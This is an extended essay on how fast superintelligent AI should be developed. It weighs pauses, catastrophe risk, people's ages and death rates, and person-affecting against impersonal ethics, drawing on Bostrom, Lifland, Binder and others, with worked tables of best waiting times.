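Bad timing could waste a pause. Bostrom warns that if it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help more. He also worries that hardware and algorithms would keep improving, so that AI would leap ahead when the pause ended. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likewise thinks that halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht prefers adjusting the speed as conditions change, but admits that nobody has yet defined how to do this.

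Advocates argue that limiting the computing power used for research would partly address the problem of a sudden leap, because it would also slow the discovery of new algorithms. A ban on large training runs alone would leave researchers free to find them. But chip factories would still be adding hardware, so the restrictions would have to end gradually. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, despite the danger of starting too early, because an international agreement would take time to negotiate.

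A harder problem is that if one country or company stops, less careful developers may continue, and an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies learn from would be less advanced and there would be fewer algorithms to steal.

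That reply works best for a short slowdown. The longer American companies held back, the more Chinese companies could achieve through their own research. Lifland accepts that the American lead is much shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires, so he wants an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing AI development.

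A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off entering cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people could decide to wait a little longer. Even if nobody procrastinates, the pause could continue indefinitely if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group may have good reason to wait a few more decades.

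A pause by one leading company would largely avoid this danger, because it would end when a rival caught up. But Bostrom thinks any company's lead is now only a few months, which might not cover even the 15-month pause in the earlier example. A global ban could last long enough, but enforcing it might require an oppressive system of control, and if governments never lifted it, development could not resume anywhere. Lifland would end the restrictions once researchers knew with high confidence how to build the systems safely, though disagreement over what counts as high confidence could postpone that indefinitely.

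How much the danger of a pause becoming permanent should count depends on how much the pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. If it would cut that risk from 50% to 14%, people now alive would benefit on average even with a 40% chance that the pause became permanent. If it would cut the risk only from 5% to 2.8%, about a 2% chance of permanence would cancel the benefit.

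## How age, illness and poverty change the best pace for a person

A launch date that suits the average person may suit hardly anyone. People who die before the launch get nothing from it, so for someone who cares only about their own lifespan, the best date depends on how soon they are likely to die. Whose interests deserve more weight and what people of different ages say they want are separate questions.

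### The best date at each age

Bostrom's formula gives a date for each age if we set the mortality hazard at one divided by a person's remaining life expectancy. Suppose again that the catastrophe risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. A 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait 12.7 years, and a 40-year-old with 40 years left, 9.4 years.

An 80-year-old with nine years left should want no delay. Waiting a year would cut the risk by five percentage points, but it would also carry an 11% chance of dying first and missing a 50% chance of a long life, an expected loss of 5.6 points.

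Age makes little difference if the only choice is between launching now and never launching. The break-even risk is about 96% for the 20-year-old and 99% for the 80-year-old. By this measure, they disagree mainly about when to launch.

Discounting changes that. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with life no better after a launch than before it, actual US death rates give a break-even risk of about 17% at age 20 and 76% at age 80. An impatient 20-year-old should therefore refuse many gambles that an equally impatient 80-year-old should accept.

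### Why young people can wait much longer

A constant hazard badly misrepresents a young person's risk of dying. For the 20-year-old, it implies a 1.7% chance of death every year. The real figure at that age is about 0.1% (0.07% in the 2024 US tables from Arias and colleagues), and it rises steeply with age.

A 20-year-old American already has the annual death rate, 0.07%, that Bostrom assumes everyone would have after a successful launch. Launching this year would therefore barely improve that person's chance of surviving the year. The benefit would come decades later, when ageing would otherwise raise their death rate, so waiting until then for more safety work would put them at very little risk.

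The table compares the best waits under the two methods. The last column uses actual death rates but starts from a risk of 10% instead of 50%.

| Age | Best wait, constant hazard | Best wait, actual US death rates | Risk at launch, actual death rates | Best wait from a 10% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12.7 years | 29 years | 2.5% | 20 years |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19.5 years | 6% | 11 years |
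| 60 | 5.6 years | 11 years | 15% | 2 years |
| 70 | 2.9 years | 7 years | 23% | None |
| 80 | None | 3 years | 37% | None |

With actual American death rates, even an 80-year-old should want a short wait if the risk starts at 50%. Launching at once is best only for people aged about 88 or older, or about 65 or older if the risk starts at 10%. Worldwide death rates are higher and would shorten most waits by a year or two when the risk starts at 50%.

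One critic in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper wrote that the paper takes the viewpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". The critic has a point about age, because the 9.4-year wait that the basic model recommends for the average person is what an American of about 65 should want.

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, an older simulation by a pseudonymous American born in 2001, shows how much the best pace for a young person depends on forecasts. It combines US death rates with predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI across all tasks, will arrive. With a median arrival date of 2034 and a pessimistic view of the danger, the author's estimated chances were 10% for dying before AGI, 35% for dying from it and 43% for living to see ageing cured.

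The author also tried later dates for AGI and a risk that starts at 15% and falls to 1% by 2060. Under these assumptions, most people had a 1% to 4% chance of dying from AI, and dying before AGI arrived became one of the two most likely outcomes. The author still thought that nearly all selfish people would do better to work on AI safety and look after their health than to speed up AI.

### What one date does to different ages

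The launch date is the same for everyone. The table shows a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, again assuming US death rates, a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress.

| Age today | Launch now | After 3 years | After 10 | After 17 | After 29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50% | 63% | 82% | 90% | 93% |
| 40 | 50% | 63% | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| 60 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 68% | 32% |
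| 80 | 50% | 54% | 36% | 9% | Almost 0% |

The 17-year wait that is best for the world's population as a whole is also close to ideal for a 40-year-old, and it leaves a 20-year-old only three percentage points worse off. It is far too long for an 80-year-old, since nine in ten would die before the launch. It is still best on average because old people are a small minority and the gains to everyone else outweigh their losses.

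If the old could choose the pace, they would impose a large loss on the young. Launching after three years would give a 20-year-old a 63% chance instead of 93%.

If safety work makes a burst of progress once the system exists, the old and the young disagree less about when to launch. On the schedule used earlier, the risk falls from 50% to 14% in 15 months and to 8% after about six years. An 80-year-old should want to launch after 15 months, and a 40-year-old after about six years. Waiting six years instead of 15 months would raise a 20-year-old's chance of living until the launch and surviving it from 86% to 91%, and waiting longer would add almost nothing. The same delay would lower an 80-year-old's chance from 81% to 61%.

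### Serious illness

When it comes to the best pace, a 20-year-old with a fatal disease is more like a very old person than like other 20-year-olds. In the model, launching at once is best for someone with a constant hazard of death and one year left on average, at any risk below about 90%.

This assumes that a launch brings cures immediately. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* instead assumes an average of five years between AGI and a cure for ageing, though the cure could come much sooner or later. After a good launch, a patient with one year left would then have a one-in-six chance of living to see a cure. With a 50% risk of catastrophe, the patient's overall chance would be about 8%, and a year's delay would reduce it to about 3%. One commenter called even the five-year average extremely wild, given how slow trials of ageing treatments are. A cure for one disease could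 come sooner than a cure for ageing, but many dying patients would gain nothing even from an immediate and successful launch.

For everyone else, a delay in treatment is a reason to launch somewhat earlier, because they will be older and frailer when treatment arrives. If cures took exactly five years to arrive, the best wait before launch would fall from 29 years to about 26 for a 20-year-old and from three years to one for an 80-year-old.

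### Poor quality of life

Bostrom also expects people whose lives are going badly to prefer an earlier launch, since they risk less and stand to gain more. The effect is small if they don't discount the future. For a 40-year-old American, even a vast improvement in life after the launch shortens the best wait only from 19.5 years to 19.

How much better life would be after a launch matters much more to people who discount the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the same 40-year-old should wait about 21 years if life would be no better than now, 12 if it would be twice as good and eight if it would be ten times as good. The effect is very large when safety work is slow. In Bostrom's own tables, which assume a constant hazard of death, the best wait when the initial risk is 80% and safety progress is 1% a year is 76 years if life gets no better, 27 if it becomes twice as good and less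 than three months if it becomes ten times as good.

Sick people can have more to lose than others assume. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them consistently underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time.

### Poor countries

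Poorer people usually die sooner than richer people of the same age, which is a reason for them to want an earlier launch. Even within a rich country, differences in health can have a large effect on the best wait. According to Arias and colleagues, a 40-year-old American Indian or Alaska Native has 36 years left on average, and a 40-year-old Asian American has 47. Poverty is only one reason for that gap. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the two groups' death rates imply best waits of about 14.5 and 24 years.

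People in poor countries are also younger, which is a reason to wait longer. Bostrom argues that this does not fully make up for their shorter lives, and that they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. He gives no averages to support this, and it looks doubtful. The median American is about 39 and has 42 years left. That is less than the world average of about 45, even though life expectancy at birth is nearly six years higher in the United States than worldwide.

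The best pace also depends on access to the treatments. Someone who may never receive them has less to gain from a launch but would still lose the rest of their ordinary life in a catastrophe. Under the constant hazard, the best wait for a 40-year-old grows from 9.4 years to 11.5 if their chance of getting the treatments is one in ten, and to almost 18 if it is one in fifty. A poor person may therefore want to hurry if they expect a much better life after a launch, but should want to wait if they expect the rich to keep the benefits.

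### Children, parents and grandparents

Few people care only about themselves. Bostrom accepts that an old person might want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but young people also love their parents and grandparents and might want an earlier launch for them. He suggests that these concerns roughly cancel out.

Caring about relatives of a different age can greatly change how long a person should want to wait before AI is launched. At US death rates, an 80-year-old's best wait rises from three years to about six if they care about two 20-year-old grandchildren, each half as much as about themselves. A 20-year-old who cares in the same way about two 80-year-old grandparents should also want to wait about six years, instead of 29. The young person's date moves much further because the grandparents would almost certainly die during a 29-year wait, whereas launching after six years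 still leaves the grandchild a 74% chance of survival.

Whether the effects cancel across a family depends on who cares about whom. For an 80-year-old with four 20-year-old grandchildren, a wait of about 28 years gives the highest total life expectancy. If each cares equally about all the others, every life gains the same extra weight, so the best date stays the same and Bostrom is right that the effects cancel.

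But the best wait falls to about nine years if the grandparent and each grandchild care about each other half as much as about themselves, while the grandchildren don't care about one another. This is because four other people then care about the grandparent, but only one cares about each grandchild. If the grandparent loves the grandchildren much more than they love the grandparent, the best wait stays near 28 years. Concern for family could therefore favour either side or neither, and Bostrom offers no evidence on how much grandparents and grandchildren care about each other.

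### Why each new group might wait again

A 40-year-old who picks a launch date 19.5 years away will be almost 60 when it comes. If a new group of 40-year-olds is in charge by then, they will do best to postpone it another nine years, because the catastrophe risk will have fallen to 6% but their chance of dying that year will be only 0.2%. The 40-year-olds who replace them will want to wait almost four years more.

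This is how the pause that Bostrom fears could keep being extended. The cost falls on those who have grown old in the meantime.

The extra delays get shorter as long as safety work keeps reducing the risk. If the people in charge are always 40, they launch after about 35 years, at a risk of 1.3%. People who were 40 at the start then have a 73% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, instead of the 86% they planned for. If the people in charge are always 60, they launch after 19 years instead of 11. If they are always 20, they never launch, because even a perfectly safe launch would not lower their chance of dying that year.

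Slow safety progress makes the problem much worse. If safety progress is 1% a year, a 40-year-old planning for their own lifetime should still launch after about 20 years, while a succession of 40-year-olds would wait about 145 years.

In Bostrom's basic model, the average person always has 40 years left, but the risk keeps falling, so a recommended wait of 9.4 years becomes 8.4 a year later. A reader in the LessWrong discussion feared that the model would recommend the same wait every year and so never reach a launch. That could happen only if the decision-makers were much younger than that average implies, or if safety work stalled while the risk was still high.

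One of the cases that worry Bostrom most is an international body with wide discretion over timing. Such a body could prevent the drift by fixing in advance the level of risk at which it would launch, but the best level also depends on age. If the risk starts at 50%, the best level for launching is 2.5% for people who are 20 today, 6% for 40-year-olds and 37% for 80-year-olds.

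## What person-affecting ethics implies for the pace

Most of the calculations so far count only people who exist now. This choice needs a defence, because a launch in 20 years would also affect more than two billion people not yet alive.

The usual defence is a person-affecting view, which rests on the principle that we should do what affects people for the better. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit contrasts this with the impersonal principle that we should increase happiness.

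### Making people happy and making happy people

Utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, but Narveson (1967) argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* that this does not commit them to having more children whenever the children would be happy. He held that only the effects of an act on people matter morally, and that "non-existent people are not just a special kind of people". Someone who decides against having a happy child therefore deprives nobody. Narveson later summed up the point by saying that utilitarians must make people happy but have no duty to create more people who would be happy.

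Most people would still think it wrong to create a child who would only suffer. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends the procreation asymmetry, the view that a child's foreseeable misery is a strong moral reason against having the child, but its foreseeable happiness is not a reason in favour. In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) explains the difference by what happens to actual people. Creating a miserable child makes an actual person suffer, whereas no actual person misses out when a happy child is never born.

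The asymmetry gives a reason for caution about AI. If a launch led to permanent servitude, the misery of everyone born into it would count against launching, but the happiness of people born after a successful launch would not count in favour.

Taken literally, the asymmetry, on which we have reason to prevent miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones, could make extinction look attractive, because any long future will contain some miserable lives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen denies that the asymmetry has this implication. On his reading, good lives can offset bad ones even if adding good lives does not by itself make the world better. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer rejects the asymmetry and thinks we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

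### A different pace creates different people

Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*.

The pace of AI development affects where people work, what they earn, whom they meet and when they have children. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, point out that almost any act has such effects. Within several years of a major change of pace, nearly every newborn would probably be someone who would not otherwise have existed. At about 132 million births a year, that could add up to most of a billion such people within a decade.

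Person-affecting ethics faces what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a hasty launch succeeds but leaves a harsh and unequal society, where children born ten years from now have lives that are only just worth living. A slower launch would have led to happier children, but different ones. The hasty launch therefore made nobody born after it worse off, yet it still seems wrong.

The same reasoning weakens the case for speed. Suppose the world delays AI, and a child born in 2036 dies of leukaemia in 2041, by which time a faster launch would have brought a cure. That child would not have existed under the faster launch, so the delay did not make the child worse off. Neither side can easily appeal to harm done to particular future people.

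Some philosophers accept that such choices wrong nobody and are therefore permissible. Others add an impersonal principle, or compare the children in one future with the children who take their place in the other. This comparison would count the harsh society as worse, but would still give no reason to create extra people.

### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom's paper uses this version, so a child born ten years from now has no weight in it, however the launch affects that child.

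Choosing a launch date today by counting only people now alive leaves out everyone born between now and the launch. In the standard example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. With actual death rates, the best wait for people now alive is then about 17 years. By that time, about 2.2 billion people would be under 17, and the launch would expose them to a 9% risk of death, which amounts to about 200 million expected deaths.

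*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) sharpens the objection with an example. Someone plants a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. If only people alive today count, and none of them will live that long, planting the bomb harms nobody who matters.

A defender of person-affecting ethics can reply that children start to count as soon as they exist, so later decision-makers will protect them. This reply works for a launch date that people can still change. If they reconsidered the date every year and counted everyone alive at the time, they would launch after 18 or 19 years instead of 17. But the reply fails for the bomb, or for an AI system with a hidden flaw, if nobody can undo the damage.

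### Counting people who will exist whatever we do

Another version counts everyone who will exist whichever option is chosen, including people not yet born. On this view, planting the bomb can be wrong, as long as doing so does not change who is born before it explodes.

On this version, the weight of a child born ten years from now depends on which launch dates we compare. If the choice is between launching this year and launching in 20 years, the child would exist in at most one of those futures and does not count. If the choice is between launching in 20 years and in 21, and nothing differs until year 20, the child will be ten by then either way and counts fully.

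This has an odd result when all three dates are available. The child would not exist if people launched this year, so the child loses all weight, even in the comparison between waiting 20 years and waiting 21. An option nobody intends to take should not affect whether the child counts.

Comparing the dates two at a time avoids this but can produce a circle. People alive now might do best with a launch in 20 years, next best with a launch today and worst with a launch in 21 years. If the children born in the meantime gain enough from the extra year, then 21 years is better than 20, 20 is better than today, and today is better than 21.

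### Counting everyone who will actually exist

Bennett's version counts all actual people, present and future. If the world does wait, a child born ten years from now will be an actual person, and so counts today.

The choice of pace determines which people will actually exist. If a good life counts as a benefit to the person who has it, the lives of children born because of the wait count in favour of having waited, and the lives of the different children born after a successful early launch count in favour of having launched. Either decision therefore looks right once people have made it, so these judgments don't help people who are still deciding.

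The best reply is that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, although philosophers dispute this. If so, the child's interests matter only when we compare futures in which the child exists. This removes the circularity but brings back the non-identity problem.

The table applies each version to the standard example.

| Who counts | Child's weight in choosing between this year and 20 years from now | Child's weight in choosing between 20 and 21 years from now | Best wait |
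| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people alive now | None | None | 17 years |
| People who will exist whatever we do | None | Full, if these are the only options | 17 to 19 years |
| Everyone who will actually exist | None, if existing is not itself a benefit | Full | 18 or 19 years |

The versions differ by only about two years. A launch roughly 40 years from now, when the risk would be below 1%, would be best for the child. But people not yet alive would make up less than a quarter of the population after 17 years, so including them changes the average only slightly. Under all three versions, people who would be born only after a successful launch lose nothing if a catastrophe prevents their birth.

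### Copies of existing people

Every version of person-affecting ethics needs a clear distinction between helping an existing person and creating a new one. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* tests that distinction with cases in which one person splits into two.

Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss a similar case involving uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it on a computer. A person could have one digital successor who lives for four years, or two who live for three years each, all equally happy. They argue that having two successors is better for the original person, because together they have six good years instead of four.

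If that is right, making millions of copies could enormously benefit someone who already exists. The person-affecting view would then face the same puzzles about numbers as the impersonal view. It could avoid them by not counting the extra copies, but Thornley argues that it would then be less person-affecting than it first seemed.

### Why the view does not favour speed by itself

Thornley (posting as EJT) writes in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024) that if such views are true, effective altruists are probably spending far too much on reducing existential risk. But extinction would still kill everyone alive, and Lewis has estimated the value of preventing those deaths.

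Lewis starts with 7.6 billion people who have an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion years of life in total. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the century, which a programme costing $1 billion a year would cut to 0.99%. His mean estimate is $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for less, but his estimate compares well with what rich countries pay for extra health care.

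Lewis calls his figures rough, and the risks in the AI debate are far higher. With 8.3 billion people who have 45 years left on average, lowering the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% would save about 37 million years of life. If that cost $1 billion, it would come to $27 per year of life saved. A person-affecting view therefore strongly supports safety work that costs money.

Safety work that delays launch is a harder case, because people die during the wait. The table shows how much one more year of waiting must reduce the risk to be worthwhile for people now alive. It assumes that 0.8% of them die during that year and that a successful launch gives the rest an average of 1,400 years of life.

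| Risk of catastrophe today | Reduction needed from a year's wait | Share of the risk this removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.33 percentage points | Under 1% |
| 10% | 0.65 points | 6.5% |
| 5% | 0.69 points | 14% |
| 1% | 0.72 points | 72% |

Even slow safety progress justifies waiting if the risk is 50%, but almost nothing justifies it if the risk is 1%. Person-affecting ethics therefore supports Barnett's case for speed if the risk is low, and a long delay if the risk is high and safety work is effective.

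### A selfish reason to fear extinction

Gustafsson and Kosonen consider what follows if someone alive today might live for many centuries. A 30-year-old American has a 0.13% chance of dying within the year. Someone who faced that same risk every year would live about 770 more years on average and have a 27% chance of reaching 1,000.

They then ask how likely a cure for ageing must be before most of a person's expected years lie more than a century ahead. Without a cure, they assume 50 years left. With one, about 94 of the 770 expected years fall within the next century and the other 676 come later. If the probability of a cure is *q*, the later years outnumber the nearer ones when:

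676*q* > 94*q* + 50(1 − *q*)

Someone who cares only about their own life, and who puts the probability of a cure (*q*) above about 8%, should care more about the time after the next century than about the time before then.

Such a person has good reason to prevent extinction. But Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that this person should also want faster life-extension research and accept more existential risk from AI than someone who cares about humanity's long future for its own sake. Fast AI progress could bring the cure in time.

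How much more risk the person-affecting view justifies depends on whether curing ageing requires superintelligence. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, agrees that the view probably favours speed at present. But it adds that anyone who holds the view should fear existential risk again once other technologies offer even a modest chance of a very long life.

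In Bostrom's simplest model, the break-even risk is 97% if nobody would live past an ordinary lifespan without superintelligence. It falls to 87% if people have a 10% chance of reaching the 1,400-year average by other means, and to 49% if they have a 50% chance.

A very long life is also less valuable if people care less about their distant future selves, as Parfit noted they may. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider weighting each future year by how much of the person's present psychology survives, with the losses compounding. Someone who kept 99% from each year to the next would value an endless life no more than 99 years with their psychology fully intact. In Bostrom's model, this weighting works like a 1% discount rate and lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 69%.

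### Whether concern for posterity counts

The analysis so far has treated people's interests as years of life. In 2026, critics on LessWrong objected that this misdescribes the people Bostrom's paper is about. One wrote that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that they may want to live in a world they understand. The same critic complained that the planner in the surgery analogy decides whether to operate while ignoring what the patient wants. Another commenter noted that many people find biological immortality repellent.

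Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and he acknowledges them in a footnote to the paper. He sees the person-affecting analysis as one voice in a "moral parliament" (an imagined assembly in which several ethical theories share the decision), not as his overall view.

A second critic thought the paper treated this one perspective as a reasonable guide for society. The critic complained that it calls surgery the right analogy without adding that this depends on the ethical theory. Bostrom replied that the title limits the paper to considerations for existing people. The critic answered that existing people care about the future of humanity, so a paper that leaves this out does not describe their considerations at all.

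The two then argued about how much people care about future people. The critic pointed to climate rules that cover the coming decades and nuclear waste policies that cover centuries. The critic also predicted that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy until they died.

Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for current citizens, and often leave debts to later generations. He thought this was closer to benefiting existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally, the approach taken in his own "Astronomical Waste". Barnett added that people discount the future heavily in their personal finances, have fewer children than ever and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. He argued that if people mostly care about themselves and their living relatives,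 counting their preferences gives much the same answer as counting their years of life.

This evidence shows that people do not give distant generations equal weight, but the critic had already agreed with that. It is much weaker evidence of whether people would mind if humanity ended. A couple who stop at one child are deciding how many children to raise, and with the world's population still growing, they have no reason to think that humanity's survival depends on them. Personal savings show how people weigh their own money now against their own money later. A driver who buys petrol may care about the climate but know that one car makes almost no difference.

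The critic's evidence is also weak. Rules on nuclear waste may partly reflect the fears of people who live near it now. The infertility example is a guess about what politicians would answer, and they might dread universal infertility for selfish reasons, since nobody would be left to run hospitals when they were old.

The best pace depends on how strong this concern is. If each living person values humanity's survival at *k* times their own long life after a launch, and humanity would otherwise survive, the break-even risk is the earlier figure divided by 1 + *k*. The last column gives the best wait in the standard example, with actual death rates and no discounting.

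| Value of humanity's survival, compared with one's own long life | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discounting | Best wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 97% | 44% | 17 years |
| A tenth as much | 88% | 40% | 17 to 18 years |
| As much | 49% | 22% | 22 years |
| Ten times as much | 9% | 4% | 37 years |

Barnett would be right about the timing if most people care only mildly about posterity, because mild concern changes the answer little. Strong concern would change it greatly, and we can't rule out from birth rates or public budgets that people care that much.

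Even if a person cares strongly about something, it may not be part of their own interests. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that the value of many people's present activities depends on future generations continuing them. A researcher working on a cure that will take a century may find the work pointless if nobody will be alive to finish it. But as Gustafsson and Kosonen note, Scheffler denies that this gives people a selfish reason to want humanity to continue after their own deaths.

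A sudden catastrophe would leave nobody alive to feel that loss. If only experiences affect a person's interests, the table's first row applies, apart from any dread people feel beforehand. If it is bad for people when their deepest wishes fail, even if they never find out, the lower rows can apply without giving any weight to the unborn.

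## What impersonal ethics implies for the pace

On an impersonal view, the good of everyone who might ever live counts, so a catastrophe is far worse than a delay of a few decades. This view still doesn't favor waiting forever, because humanity could die out from other causes in the meantime. How long people should wait depends on how likely that is, and hardly at all on the deaths of individuals.

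### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. Advanced technology might use each star's energy to run 10^42 computer operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. If computers could run human minds, the supercluster could support about 10^38 people at once. Each century of delay in settling it would forgo roughly that many lives, or about 10^29 a second.

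Bostrom also gives a lower estimate that does not require simulated people. With ten billion biological humans living around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. About two people now die of ordinary causes each second.

Extinction would be far worse than delay, because it would prevent all of those lives. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, as much as lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain in expectation. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The number of people per star affects the loss and the gain equally, so this result does not depend on which estimate is right.

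Bostrom sums up the lesson for utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!" Others can accept it too, including people who value friendship, beauty or noble character as well as happiness, if they think that a good life counts for no less when many other people also have one, and that when it is lived matters little or not at all. The argument fails for anyone who thinks, like Narveson, that creating happy people does no good in itself.

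Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian would face a harder choice. If nobody now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, which he considered a very large disaster but comparable to world poverty or disease. He then argued that it would be unwise to put the chance of radical life extension in our time below about 1%. If very long lives keep their value, even a small chance of one is worth a great deal to people now alive. To benefit, they would have to avoid extinction and also survive until the technology arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore put more emphasis on speed than a utilitarian who counts everyone, who should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

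### How long to wait for the sake of the species

Accepting ten million years of delay to reduce risk by one percentage point makes sense only if humanity could wait safely, and it probably could not. If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes were 0.1%, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting even 10,000 years. A year of waiting would then lower humanity's chance of survival by up to a tenth of a percentage point, so reducing AI risk by one percentage point would be worth about ten years of delay if the launch were otherwise nearly safe.

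Binder published a simple model online that turns this into a rule. It assumes that an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from every other threat, that a misaligned one would cause extinction, and that the only aim is to reach the good outcome. If *μ* is the yearly background risk of extinction, and AI risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*, the chance of success with a launch after *t* years is:

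e^(−*μt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))

The first part is the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work raises the second part by a larger proportion than background dangers lower the first. The two balance when AI risk has fallen to:

launch-now threshold = *μ*/(*μ* + *r*)

Suppose AI risk starts at 50%, safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. In the first year, the chance of a good launch rises from 50% to 55%. This 10% relative gain far exceeds the 0.1% loss from background risk, so waiting is clearly right. After about 38 years, AI risk falls to 0.94%. Another year would then raise the chance of a good launch only from 99.06% to 99.15%, which barely makes up for the background risk. Launching at that point gives humanity an overall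 chance of success of about 95%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

The formula has no term for ordinary deaths. Roughly three billion people would die of ordinary causes during those 38 years, but humanity would survive as long as others were born. Counting each death as one lost life would add far too little to change the date. With Bostrom's lower estimate of 10^23 future people, 62 million deaths a year would be equivalent to an extra extinction risk of less than one in a quadrillion.

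Binder's threshold has almost the same form as the one in Bostrom's timing model, but it uses the species' chance of going extinct in a given year instead of a person's chance of dying. A person's chance is much higher, which is why counting only people now alive gives a best wait of about 17 years in the same example.

The table shows how much Binder's rule depends on the background risk, with AI risk starting at 50%.

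| Background risk per year | Risk at launch, 10% safety progress | Best wait, 10% progress | Best wait, 50% progress | Best wait, 1% progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 59 years | 12 years | 390 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 8 years | 170 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years | 5 years | 3 months |

Nobody knows which row is right. If the background risk is as high as 1% a year, someone who cares only about the species should want about the same date as someone who cares only about the living. They also agree on the date if safety work progresses quickly once the system exists and then slows to 1% a year. On the schedule used earlier, Binder's rule gives a wait of about six years if the background risk is 0.1% a year, but more than 200 years if it is 0.01%.

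Impersonal ethics gives little support to a permanent ban. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. If a successful launch of superintelligence would extend that to a billion years, the break-even risk is 99.9999%, higher than the 97% for people who count only their own lives. A permanent ban makes sense in this model only if people could remove nearly all the other dangers without superintelligence.

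*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) also argues that stopping technological progress is not safe. Once dangerous technology exists, further progress can lower the risk by providing solutions and by making society rich enough to pay for more safety. The paper finds that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. This is a stronger argument against a general halt to technology than against a pause on superintelligence, because such a pause would let other research continue.

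Binder points out that people and governments who care mainly about their own survival will accept more AI risk than is best for humanity. Suppose a government believes it has a 1% chance each year of perishing in a nuclear war. It should be willing to launch at an AI risk of up to 8.7%. If AI risk is 12% and researchers publish a technique that lowers it to 7%, the government will launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1%. A real advance in safety could therefore raise the total risk of extinction.

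A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives two further reasons to expect too little caution. Later generations would suffer most of the loss from extinction but have no say in today's decisions, and every country benefits from a safer world whether or not it helps pay for one.

### Predicting the distant future

Barnett objects that nobody can foresee the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years, even with plenty of data. Almost nobody would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years. He therefore compares policies by their effects over the next few decades, which he thinks are the only effects we can predict reliably.

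This is a good reason to distrust most claims about the distant future, but extinction is unusually easy to predict in one respect, because it is permanent, whereas the effects of a housing policy may fade or reverse. The argument for caution depends on future lives being good on balance, but not on a forecast of how people will live in a million years. As Mogensen notes, someone who is confident that those lives would be good must still ask how good the future would be before deciding how much priority to give to extinction risk.

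It is harder to predict whether a delay would lower the risk at all. That prediction covers the next few years or decades, and both Barnett and his opponents need evidence for their answers. If he is right that waiting achieves almost nothing, a utilitarian who counts everyone has no reason to wait either.

### When huge numbers decide everything

Another objection is that this reasoning gives people now alive almost no weight. With 10^23 future lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 100 billion lives in expectation, about twelve times the present population. A planner who followed the reasoning strictly would let billions of living people die to achieve that reduction in risk. Many people take this as a reason to reject the reasoning.

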